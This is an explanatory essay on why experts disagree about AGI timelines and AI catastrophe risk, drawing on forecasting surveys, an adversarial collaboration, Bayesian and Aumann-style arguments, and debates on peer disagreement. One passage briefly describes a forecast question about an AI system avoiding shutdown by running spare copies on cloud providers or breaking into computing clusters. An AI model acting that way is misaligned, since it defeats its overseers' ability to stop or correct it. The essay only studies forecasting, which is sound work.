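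### Different evidence

People who argued over the LEAP scenarios also disagreed about current AI. According to the institute's author, some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Bouchard thought the same description was close to AGI. Experts who differ this much about current systems will also differ about 2030, so it helps to ask them to estimate today's value before they forecast.

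Staff at the leading AI companies see unreleased models, which makes the gap between them and everyone else the largest difference in access to evidence. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from both groups in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more skeptical than the company staff that it would lead to explosive growth. By contrast, Murphy and colleagues found that professional field explained very little of the disagreement within LEAP.

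These results are compatible. Only about 8% of LEAP's 339 experts, or around 27 people, worked at a top laboratory, so most of its 76 industry experts must have worked elsewhere. Working in industry therefore doesn't reliably indicate who has inside information. Field and colleagues' sample is also too small to measure how large the divide is across the field. Even a large gap between laboratory staff and academics wouldn't prove that inside information caused it, because people who already expect rapid progress may be more likely to join a laboratory.

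People can disagree even when the evidence is public. Anyone can look up METR's time-horizon measurements, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that median forecasts for when AI would reach an eight-hour horizon ranged from 2028 among superforecasters to 2037 among the public.

A stronger test is to have people with opposing views study the same material together. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023 in an adversarial collaboration, a joint effort by people who disagree to find out why. They examined the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. Forecasting that risk depends on forecasting capabilities, but it is a separate question.

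The institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, found through the effective altruism community and staff of Open Philanthropy, the grant maker that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

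The median skeptic put the risk at 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Participants could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

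The institute had chosen these people because they disagreed strongly, and a more typical group might have converged further. But the project is still the most direct evidence for Sarma and colleagues' claim that AGI forecasts in general still differ substantially after people share definitions and information. They based that claim on a review of published forecasts rather than an experiment.

### Different models

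When definitions and evidence don't explain a disagreement, the next thing to examine is each side's model of how AI will develop. Sarma and colleagues trace most of the disagreement about AGI to three cruxes, or questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together.

The capability crux is whether developers can reach AGI by applying more computing power and data to present methods or will need fundamentally new ones. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides already predict that such models will score higher on benchmarks, but they disagree about whether the models will also handle tasks unlike anything in their training data, so benchmark scores alone won't settle the question.

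The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI-level systems would change the economy. It is especially hard to resolve because both sides can explain the same data. In a randomized trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. A skeptic can take this as a sign of slow progress in the workplace, while an optimist can reply that factories also gained little from electricity at first, and that a system able to learn a job by itself wouldn't face the same obstacles.

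The takeoff crux is how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level at key intellectual tasks. Some researchers expect AI to automate AI research and compress years of progress into months, while others expect shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to slow progress. The share of AI research done by AI systems would be useful evidence, but most of the records needed to measure it are private. Even a rising share wouldn't settle the question, because more automation might be needed just to keep progress at its current pace.

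Experts may also use the same term differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines takeoff by the time between human-level and superintelligent AI, and calls it fast if it lasts minutes to days. The researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. If AI went from human-level to superintelligent within days inside a laboratory but took years to change the economy, the takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's.

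Sarma and colleagues show how the answers combine into recognizable positions. People who think present methods are sufficient and that AI will accelerate its own development typically expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Those who think a few targeted innovations are still missing tend to say the mid-2030s or 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits say the 2050s or later. Economic skeptics may accept any of these dates but disagree with the other groups about what happens afterward.

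Conditional forecasts can show which part of a model two groups disagree about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% for experts in AI forecasting and 8% for superforecasters. When the superforecasters assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, their estimate rose to 18%. So part of their skepticism was about whether such systems would arrive. To know how much of the gap this explains, one would also need the experts' estimate under the same assumption, which would presumably be above 20%.

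Karger and colleagues used the same approach on a larger scale to find out whether economists disagree about AI itself or about its effects. Each of the 69 economists in their main sample gave the chance that AI progress by 2030 would best be described as slow, moderate or rapid, then forecast economic outcomes under each scenario and overall. For some outcomes, the economists also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, overall and for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted distributions to these answers and worked out what each economist's answers implied if progress was not rapid. They then divided the total variance separately by scenario and by forecaster.

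| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For GDP growth, disagreement made up 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of it was about what AI would do to the economy. The economists also disagreed about how fast AI would progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But these views had little effect on their growth forecasts. The median growth forecast was 3.3% under rapid progress and about 2.3% under a mixture of the other two scenarios, so raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20%, the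 range covered by the middle half of economists, adds only about 0.13 percentage points to expected growth. By comparison, the middle half of growth forecasts under rapid progress alone ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

Similarly, LEAP respondents in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than Karger and colleagues' participants had, but their economic forecasts were almost the same.

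Karger and colleagues were responding to Cunningham (2025), who concluded that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". Both could be right about the people they studied, since few of the economists expected anything like the explosive growth that some in the AI industry predict. The scenarios are also broad, so one economist might take "rapid" to mean AI that barely meets the description, while another might imagine systems far beyond it. The calculation would count the resulting gap between their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because people who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. They also had to drop between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the overall and conditional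 answers were inconsistent.

The spread of economists' GDP forecasts is poor evidence of how much they disagree about what AI will be able to do.

### Different prior beliefs

Two people can accept the same evidence, agree on what it means, and still make very different forecasts because they started with different beliefs. Suppose one forecaster initially gives a 50% chance that present methods will lead to AGI, and another gives 1%. They then see a result that both consider three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by three. The first moves from odds of 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%, and the second from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. The gap between them grows from 49 percentage points to about 72.

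An analyst can look for the source of a disagreement by asking each expert how much more likely a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If their answers are similar but their conclusions differ, they probably started with different beliefs about the claim. If their answers differ, they are using different models to interpret the evidence.

Participants in the adversarial collaboration described very different starting points, though the collaboration didn't use this exact test. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought rapid human extinction was unlikely. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when many large mammals disappeared after humans spread across the continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical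 arguments, which the skeptics distrusted as a way of forecasting.

Some of the gap was about timing. When the institute asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the median skeptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Many skeptics expected AI to far surpass people in every relevant field, but much later than the concerned participants did. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The long-run question changed both the period and the list of harms, so it can't show how much of the convergence came from the longer period alone.

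### Choosing the questions worth watching

Once the analyst has a list of possible cruxes, the next task is to decide which are worth the effort of tracking. A simple ranking uses the expected change in a person's forecast. Let *T* be the target event, such as AGI by 2035, and let *C* be a "yes" to the crux question. The forecaster gives P(*C*) and two conditional forecasts, P(*T* | *C*) and P(*T* | not *C*). Before the answer arrives, the forecast should equal the weighted average of the two:

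P(*T*) = P(*C*) P(*T* | *C*) + [1 − P(*C*)] P(*T* | not *C*).

The expected size of the change when the answer arrives is then

2 P(*C*) [1 − P(*C*)] |P(*T* | *C*) − P(*T* | not *C*)|.

A good question has an uncertain answer that matters to the forecast. The overall forecast should equal the average of the forecasts under each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, so it can be used to check a forecaster's answers for consistency. A forecaster who gives rapid progress an 8% chance overall, and 18% if AI can do month-long research projects, can't consistently put the chance of such AI above 44% (0.08/0.18), because the overall forecast would then have to be higher than 8%.

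Suppose forecaster A gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and forecaster B gives it 10%. They consider three questions. Will an AI system complete month-long research projects to a professional standard by 2029? Will the largest training run of 2029 use ten times as much computing power as the largest of 2027? Will the best score on an existing coding benchmark pass 95% by the end of 2027? The expected gap in the last column uses the average of A's and B's probabilities of a "yes".

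| Question | Chance of yes (A, B) | A's forecast if yes, if no | B's forecast if yes, if no | Expected change (A, B) | Expected gap afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 60%, 20% | 80%, 30% | 30%, 5% | 24, 8 points | 35 points |
| Training run | 50%, 50% | 80%, 40% | 18%, 2% | 20, 8 points | 50 points |
| Benchmark score | 95%, 90% | 61%, 41% | 10.5%, 5.5% | 1.9, 0.9 points | 49.4 points |

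The benchmark question is nearly useless because both forecasters already expect a "yes". The research and training questions are about equally informative for each forecaster individually, but only the research question is likely to narrow the gap between them. A and B give the training run the same probability. A "yes" would widen the gap to 62 points and a "no" would narrow it to 38, which averages out at the original 50. In general, if two people agree on how likely each answer is, they can't expect the answer to reduce the percentage-point gap between them on average. To find questions that will narrow it, an analyst should look for events that matter to both sides and to which they give different probabilities.

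The adversarial collaboration used a similar approach. Participants proposed questions, most of which would resolve by 2030, and the institute calculated how much each answer should move the two groups. The question expected to bring them closest together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems had certain abilities to act autonomously. By this estimate, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The indicators they examined for 2030 therefore explained little of their disagreement about 2100.

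Individual forecasters could still learn something from such questions. For at least half of each group, the best question was at least 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. The institute illustrated this with a concerned participant whose 25% forecast would fall to 6.2% after a "yes", which had a 20% chance, and rise to 29.7% after a "no", an expected change of 7.5 points. For a skeptic at 1%, a comparable question would raise the forecast to 3.4% after a "yes" or lower it to 0.4% after a "no". The expected change is only about 0.9 points, even though a "yes" would more than triple the forecast. Ranking by percentage points therefore undervalues questions about unlikely events, and for these an analyst may prefer to measure the change in odds.

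Near-term capability questions may have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on questions about 2025 as those who expected it later. If both groups make similar predictions for the coming year, that year's results can't do much to show which group is right.

All such rankings also depend on people knowing how they would react to future news. And the questions have to be worded exactly. One condition in the METR question was that an AI system could avoid being shut down. That might mean paying several cloud providers to run spare copies, or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which is far harder. Two participants could have given the same probability while imagining different events.

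One of the most informative questions for both groups in the collaboration was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thought the most likely reason was that a change of mind among people the groups trusted would signal important new information. But an outsider using this crux would still need to know what had persuaded the peers.

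## Judging how much uncertainty the disagreement implies

Watching cruxes will not settle the matter soon, so a reader still has to decide how unsure to be about AGI. A common answer is that if the experts are this far apart, nobody knows. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Experts give widely different forecasts of when AGI will arrive.
2. If the available evidence pointed to a rough date, people who knew the evidence and reasoned well would give similar forecasts.
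3. The experts know the evidence and reason well.
4. So the available evidence does not point to a rough date.
5. The experts also disagree about which model of AI progress is right.
6. So the date of AGI is deeply uncertain.

Under Lempert, Popper and Bankes's definition, people who cannot agree on a model face deep uncertainty, even if one of them has excellent reasons and the rest have none. Because this describes the group, it does not determine how wide a range any one person should hold, or whether a single probability can express that person's uncertainty. Those questions depend mostly on whether the experts know the evidence and reason well, and on whether good reasoners with the same evidence must agree. People also infer confidence from agreement, and simple algebra shows why that is unsafe.

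### What the spread proves

Suppose *N* experts give central forecasts *x*ᵢ with mean *x̄*, and the outcome is *y*. Each expert's error is (*xᵢ* − *x̄*) + (*x̄* − *y*), the distance from the group's mean plus the mean's own error. Squaring this and averaging over the experts gives

(1/*N*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *y*)² = (*x̄* − *y*)² + (1/*N*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)².

The cross term is zero because the forecasts' deviations from their mean sum to zero. The experts' average squared error therefore equals the squared error of their mean forecast plus the variance among their forecasts.

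Suppose three experts forecast that the best AI system will score 30, 50 and 70 on a benchmark, and it scores 94. Their errors are 64, 44 and 24 points, so their average squared error is 2,203. This is the sum of the squared error of the mean forecast, which is 1,936 because the mean of 50 misses by 44 points, and the variance among the forecasts, which is 267. The table compares this case with two others.

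| Forecasts | Outcome | Average squared error | Squared error of the mean | Variance among forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 70 | 94 | 2,203 | 1,936 | 267 |
| 30, 50, 70 | 50 | 267 | 0 | 267 |
| 49, 50, 51 | 94 | 1,937 | 1,936 | 0.7 |

The experts' average error is at least as large as the spread of their forecasts. Whatever score the system gets, forecasts of 30, 50 and 70 will have a root-mean-square error of at least 16 points (the square root of 267). Likewise, if panelists' median dates for AGI have a standard deviation of 15 years and AGI does arrive, their typical miss will be at least 15 years. The mean of the forecasts may still be exactly right, as in the second row. The spread also sets no upper limit on the error, since the experts in the third row almost agree and their mean is as wrong as in the first. The spread gives no information about shared error, which is the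 error all the experts have in common.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, applied this reasoning to groups of neural networks that answer the same question. They called the disagreement among the networks "ambiguity" and noted that researchers can measure it without knowing the correct answers. To estimate the group's total error, however, they had to combine it with cross-validation, which tests the networks on examples with known answers that were left out of their training. AGI forecasters can measure ambiguity in the same way, but they have no known answers to test their forecasts against.

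### What economists found

Economists have studied this question longest because many surveys of forecasters collect only a single number from each person, so researchers who wanted a measure of uncertainty used the spread of those numbers instead. Researchers can test how well that substitute works with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose panelists have given both point forecasts of inflation and growth and probabilities for ranges of outcomes since the late 1960s. The panel has averaged about 32 people per quarter in recent decades.

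*Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) used matched point forecasts and probabilities to compare disagreement among forecasters with each forecaster's own uncertainty. The standard deviation of the point forecasts tended to understate the uncertainty in the forecasters' probabilities, and the two measures were only modestly correlated.

Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng explained why in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010). They divided each forecaster's error into a common part, caused by shocks that nobody on the panel foresaw, and an individual part. Disagreement reflects only the individual part, so

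uncertainty = disagreement + variance of common shocks.

If the common variance is 300 and the individual variance is 100, a forecaster's typical error is 20 points (the square root of 400), but the forecasts have a standard deviation of only 10. Averaging a very large panel would remove the individual errors and still leave a typical error of about 17. Lahiri and Sheng concluded that disagreement is a reasonable stand-in for uncertainty when the economy is stable, but a poor one when it is volatile or the forecast reaches far ahead, because common shocks then matter more. AGI forecasts reach decades ahead, and a war that closed the main chip factories or an unexpected training method would push every forecaster's error in the same direction.

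Later researchers mostly tested whether disagreement and stated uncertainty move together from quarter to quarter. Paolo Giordani and Paul Söderlind (2003) found that the two did in the US survey, but other economists objected to how they had fitted curves to forecasts that used only two ranges. Rich and Tracy found mixed support in the same survey. Rich, Song and Tracy found a very weak relationship in the European Central Bank's version of the survey, in *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*. Gianna Boero, Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis at first found little connection among the Bank of England's outside forecasters. When they added the years of the global financial crisis, the correlation became strong, but most of it came from a few observations at the start of the crisis.

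It helps to ask each expert for a range instead of relying on the spread between experts, but stated ranges can also mislead. Rich and colleagues found no correspondence between changes in forecasters' stated uncertainty and changes in their accuracy. Stated ranges also depend on the answer intervals a survey offers. In 2014 the US survey halved the width of its intervals for one measure of inflation, from 1 percentage point to 0.5. Forecasters had been using about four intervals and would have needed about eight to express the same beliefs. On average they used five, so the range they covered shrank from about 4 points to 2.5. In *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, Knüppel and Pavlova (2026) showed that measured uncertainty about this kind of inflation fell sharply when the intervals changed, while uncertainty about two similar measures with unchanged intervals stayed about the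 same. They warn that many earlier findings from the survey, including those of Giordani and Söderlind, Lahiri and Sheng, and Rich and Tracy, depend on the interval widths in the data.

These results apply only partly to AI. The economists were forecasting quantities that governments publish every quarter, and most of the tests concern changes over time, whereas a reader of an AGI survey wants to know the level of uncertainty at one time. But disagreement understates uncertainty for the same reason in both fields, because a shock common to all forecasts does not show up in the spread between them. Long-range disagreement may also have a different source from short-range disagreement. Ahn and Farmer (2025), in *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations*, found that in normal times long-horizon disagreement about inflation comes from forecasters' long-term beliefs. If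 the same is true of AGI, a wide spread for 2050 may mostly reflect differences in what people believed before they looked at any recent results.

### When disagreement overstates the uncertainty

Forecasts can also be more spread out than the evidence justifies. The simplest cause is that some respondents know little about the question. Suppose 80 informed experts forecast a benchmark score with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5, and 20 others pick numbers at random between 0 and 100. The standard deviation of all 100 forecasts is about 14, nearly three times that of the informed group, although the guessers have added no information. The interquartile range grows only from about 7 points to 8.5. An analyst who suspects guessing can ask panelists for today's value along with the forecast, then see how much the spread shrinks among those who get it roughly right.

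Incentives can lead forecasters who privately agree to publish different forecasts. If 100 forecasters all expect AGI in 2035 and a magazine will profile whoever comes closest, those who say 2035 would have to share the credit, so each has a reason to pick a year that nobody else has taken. Reputation can have a similar effect without a prize, if a startling forecast wins an audience or shows loyalty to a group.

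Selection can also exaggerate disagreement. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration ended far apart, but the organizers had recruited them for their opposing views, so the gap between them doesn't measure how divided the wider field was. Public debates have the same bias, because a host who wants an argument will invite people from the two ends of the range.

The most important case is when one side is better informed. How uncertain a reader should be then depends partly on whether they can identify who knows more. Suppose 49 outsiders give a 20% chance that a laboratory will release a model this week, and an employee who has read the launch announcement gives 99%. A reader who can tell which forecast is the employee's should be nearly certain of the release, while one who can't should stay close to 20%.

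Identifying the better forecasters is often hard, even with good records. Antonello D'Agostino, Kieran McQuinn and Karl Whelan (2012) compared the accuracy of forecasters in a US survey with the accuracy they would have had if their forecasts had been randomly shuffled among them. After setting aside a group of poor performers, they found little evidence that any of the rest were notably better than the others. Staff at AI companies have an advantage because they get early access to new models, but a lead of a few months helps a lot in forecasting next year's systems and very little in forecasting those of 2045.

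### When agreement understates it

Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence when they rely on the same data. LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave similar forecasts for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026, probably because they were all extending the same published series. If METR's tasks turned out to be unlike ordinary work, everyone who used the series to forecast ordinary work would be wrong in the same direction.

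*Generating Accurate and Diverse Members of a Neural-network Ensemble* recounts a 1990 proof by Hansen and Salamon that if networks err less than half the time on an example, and err independently of one another, the expected error of a group falls to zero as the group grows. The paper adds that such assumptions rarely hold in practice. They are no more likely to hold for forecasters who read the same reports and follow the same colleagues. If ten forecasters copy one analyst, their forecasts together provide no more evidence than the analyst's alone.

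Survey methods can encourage forecasters to copy one another. Researchers can't score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so some use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that once a tournament publishes its median estimates, later participants can anchor on them and adjust only slightly. The range of forecasts would then narrow from one tournament to the next even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

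Forecasters can also share a blind spot, in which case their disagreement understates the uncertainty. In late 2019, economists mostly expected the US economy to grow by around 2% in 2020. It shrank because of a pandemic that their forecasts had not allowed for, and the narrow spread of those forecasts did not reflect that risk. In AI, Todd's comparison found that every group had made the same error of underestimating recent progress.

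Agreement can grow as the situation becomes less certain. In *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty*, Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement in a monthly survey of at least 500 US households from 1978 to 2019, using how evenly people split between "better" and "worse" when asked about the economy. Their overall disagreement index had a correlation of −0.63 with a standard measure of macroeconomic uncertainty. People tended to agree more in recessions, when uncertainty was higher. In their model, larger shocks to the economy itself raise uncertainty and reduce disagreement, while noisier information raises both. The respondents were consumers, not experts, and they judged the direction of the economy instead of giving numbers. Still, the finding shows that greater uncertainty doesn't always come with more disagreement. A dramatic AI release could similarly lead forecasters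 to agree that advances will come sooner, while making the consequences harder to predict.

### Should experts who disagree move toward each other?

The panel's members also have to interpret the disagreement, since each knows that equally qualified people have reached different answers. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved a theorem that seems to rule out such disagreement. If two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal. "Common knowledge" means that both know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

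The proof starts with the narrowest fact about the world that is common knowledge between the two. This fact covers various situations that the first person's private information could distinguish. In every one of them, the first person would give the event the same probability, *q*₁, because otherwise that number would not be common knowledge. Averaging over the situations therefore gives *q*₁ as the probability of the event given the shared fact alone. The same reasoning applied to the second person gives *q*₂. Both started from the same prior, so both are calculating the same quantity, and *q*₁ = *q*₂.

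Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every bias as equally likely. Each then privately sees one toss, and the first sees heads while the second sees tails. They now put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. Once they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. In a harder version, the first person sees three heads and one tail, and the second sees one head and three tails. Their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3, but neither knows how many tosses the other saw, and an estimate of 2/3 could come from one toss or four. They may have to exchange revised estimates several times before they agree. An AGI date given without its reasons has the same problem, because it could rest on ten years of research or on one impressive demonstration.

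Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's number. Suppose there are four equally likely states of the world, the event happens in states 1 and 4, and the true state is 1. One expert knows only that the state is 1 or 2 and gives the event a probability of 1/2. The other knows only that the state isn't 4 and gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's answer. But the second expert can't rule out state 3, in which the first wouldn't know whether the second's answer was 1/3 or 1. Their answers are therefore not common knowledge, and they can go on disagreeing without either making a mistake.

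The very different starting points in the adversarial collaboration suggest that AI forecasters also lack a common prior. Aumann thought that heartfelt disagreement between people who respect each other might be evidence against common priors, but not conclusive evidence, because each may suspect the other of a systematic bias. He also noted that reconciling probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not when the priors differ. Before asking a panel for a consensus, it is therefore worth finding out whether its members differ in their information or in their priors.

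Even a common prior may not be enough to guarantee agreement. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identified four unstated assumptions in the proof. It must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that each revises beliefs by the standard rule of conditional probability, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that each has learned only truths. Lederman gave examples showing that if any one of these assumptions is weakened, people with the same prior and common knowledge of each other's probabilities can still disagree. So lasting disagreement between AI experts does not prove that anyone is irrational.

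Lederman aimed to defend a version of the Uniqueness Thesis, which holds that a given body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to a claim. The argument from expert disagreement to uncertainty relies on a similar premise, that good reasoners with the same evidence would give similar forecasts. If the thesis is false, one expert could rationally give AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and another 10% on the same evidence. Their disagreement would then not be a sign that either had missed something, but an outsider would have no obvious way to choose between them.

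Philosophers have asked how a person should respond when an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning, disagrees with them. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen describes two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. If both have been equally reliable in the past, it seems wrong for either to stay confident, and each should think the two answers about equally likely. Adam Elga defends a similar position, the equal-weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007).

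Thomas Kelly replied in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that the original evidence still counts. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of AGI by 2035. One expert says 10%, and a peer misjudges the evidence and says 60%. If both move to 35%, the equal-weight view seems to treat them as equally reasonable, even though only one of them read the evidence correctly. Kelly would instead have each expert base their belief on all the evidence, including the fact that a peer disagrees. An expert who reasoned well may then move less than halfway. But an expert who reasoned badly usually feels just as sure, and will apply the advice in the same way.

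Elga's own account is less demanding in a case like AI than in the restaurant case. People should judge whether someone is a peer without relying on the disputed question, which is easy for the friends in the restaurant because they have divided many bills before. But large disagreements usually come with related ones. The expert at 60% and the expert at 10% probably also disagree about whether present methods are enough, how quickly AI will speed up research, and how much benchmarks measure. To each expert, the other will seem wrong about several connected questions, and there may be little common ground left on which to rate the other as equally reliable. Elga accepts that people in this position need not give each other equal weight.

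That permits both experts to hold firm, and neither has a record of forecasting AGI that would favor one over the other. An expert who knows this has good reason to allow that their own approach may be the faulty one. In practice, that means keeping their central forecast if the arguments for it still seem sound, while giving meaningful probability to the other side's dates.

Unlike an expert, an outsider who has read only the survey results hasn't assessed the evidence and so can't stand by it. The experts' numbers are most of the evidence that outsider has. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib quotes, describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". An outsider with no reason to favor either expert would average 60% and 10% and bet at 35%. An outsider who can follow the arguments is partly in the expert's position and may lean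 toward the side that answers objections better, but in an unfamiliar field a fluent explanation isn't enough to judge which side that is.

### When to keep a set of probabilities

A 35% forecast made this way looks the same as one from a single model that gives 35%. Some philosophers therefore represent a person's belief by a set of probability distributions, one for each model that the person can't rule out. The two experts would give a set that runs from 10% to 60%. In economics, Rossi, Sekhposyan and Soupre (2020) make a related distinction between uncertainty about the outcome when the probability distribution is known and uncertainty about which distribution is right, and they estimate both from the US forecasting survey.

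The difference matters only if it would change a decision. Suppose AGI by 2035 would cause a loss of 100 units. A full preparation program costs 20 units and would prevent the whole loss, so it beats doing nothing if the probability of AGI by 2035 is above 20%. A modest program costs 5 units and would prevent 80 units of the loss, so it beats doing nothing if the probability is above 6.25%.

| | Threshold | At 10% | At 60% | At the average, 35% |
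|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from the full program | 20% | −10 | +40 | +15 |
| Expected gain from the modest program | 6.25% | +3 | +43 | +23 |

Everyone on the panel should prefer the modest program to doing nothing, whether the probability is 10% or 60%, so they don't need to agree on a probability to make that choice. If the full program were the only option, the choice would depend on which expert is right. Averaging the estimates to 35% would favor the full program, but only because the two models were given equal weight. Reporting the set of estimates shows that the result depends on this weighting.

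Using a set of probabilities has drawbacks. Someone has to choose its endpoints, and 10% is no easier to defend than 8%. A set doesn't rank options by itself, so whoever uses it also needs a rule, such as choosing the option whose worst expected result is least bad. New evidence may not narrow the set, because evidence that supports a claim equally strongly under two models can still move their probabilities further apart. Using a set doesn't remove the puzzle about disagreement either. Lederman notes that Aumann's theorem extends to sets, so under its conditions two people who share a starting set can't agree to disagree about the result.

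A set of probabilities makes sense when the experts rely on rival models rather than different estimates within one model, when nobody has a defensible way to weight those models, and when the probability at which the decision changes falls within the range of their forecasts. Much of the disagreement about AGI meets the first two conditions. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores usually don't, because forecasters can check past scores and use the errors to weight their methods. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) makes a similar case for risk assessment. Lohn writes that expert judgment may be the best evidence available on AI catastrophe, but that policymakers don't have to collect it as probabilities.

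### Are some probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but there is no such theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, and the judgments vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of AI experts put the risk by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Three quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

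Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't reveal skill at judging very unlikely events, so a good record doesn't justify trusting those forecasts without an explanation. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But an evaluator would need on the order of a hundred million resolved forecasts to tell them apart with 95% confidence under a logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Averaging many forecasters doesn't help if they share a bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect one. For example, people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

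The underlying political objection is that a government owes people reasons for restricting what they may do, and an unexplained number isn't a reason. This is a strong argument against using a survey median as the main justification for a costly law, but a weaker one for any particular alternative. One reader commented that uncertainty also applies to the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, so that claim needs support too. The essay deliberately omits reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the ground that those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof.

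Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in capability forecasts, which they think can be useful because AI milestones are frequent enough for forecasters to show skill. They worry instead about how the milestones are defined. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance that AI would reach "parity" with humans before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that number, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought exam results were weak evidence of whether AI could replace workers. Forecasting a date for AGI falls somewhere between the two cases. It avoids the problem with tiny probabilities, since few experts give AGI this century a one-in-a-million chance. But forecasters still lack close precedents and an accepted theory, and AGI will arrive at most once.

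Cotra (2026) responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in *Science and speculation*. Cotra is seriously concerned about extinction from AI and strongly disagrees with them about the risk, but has considerable sympathy for their standard of evidence. Courts exclude even informative rumors, and science likewise admits only certain kinds of evidence, so that people with different priors and interests can eventually agree. Cotra expects that loosening the standard would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI regulation.

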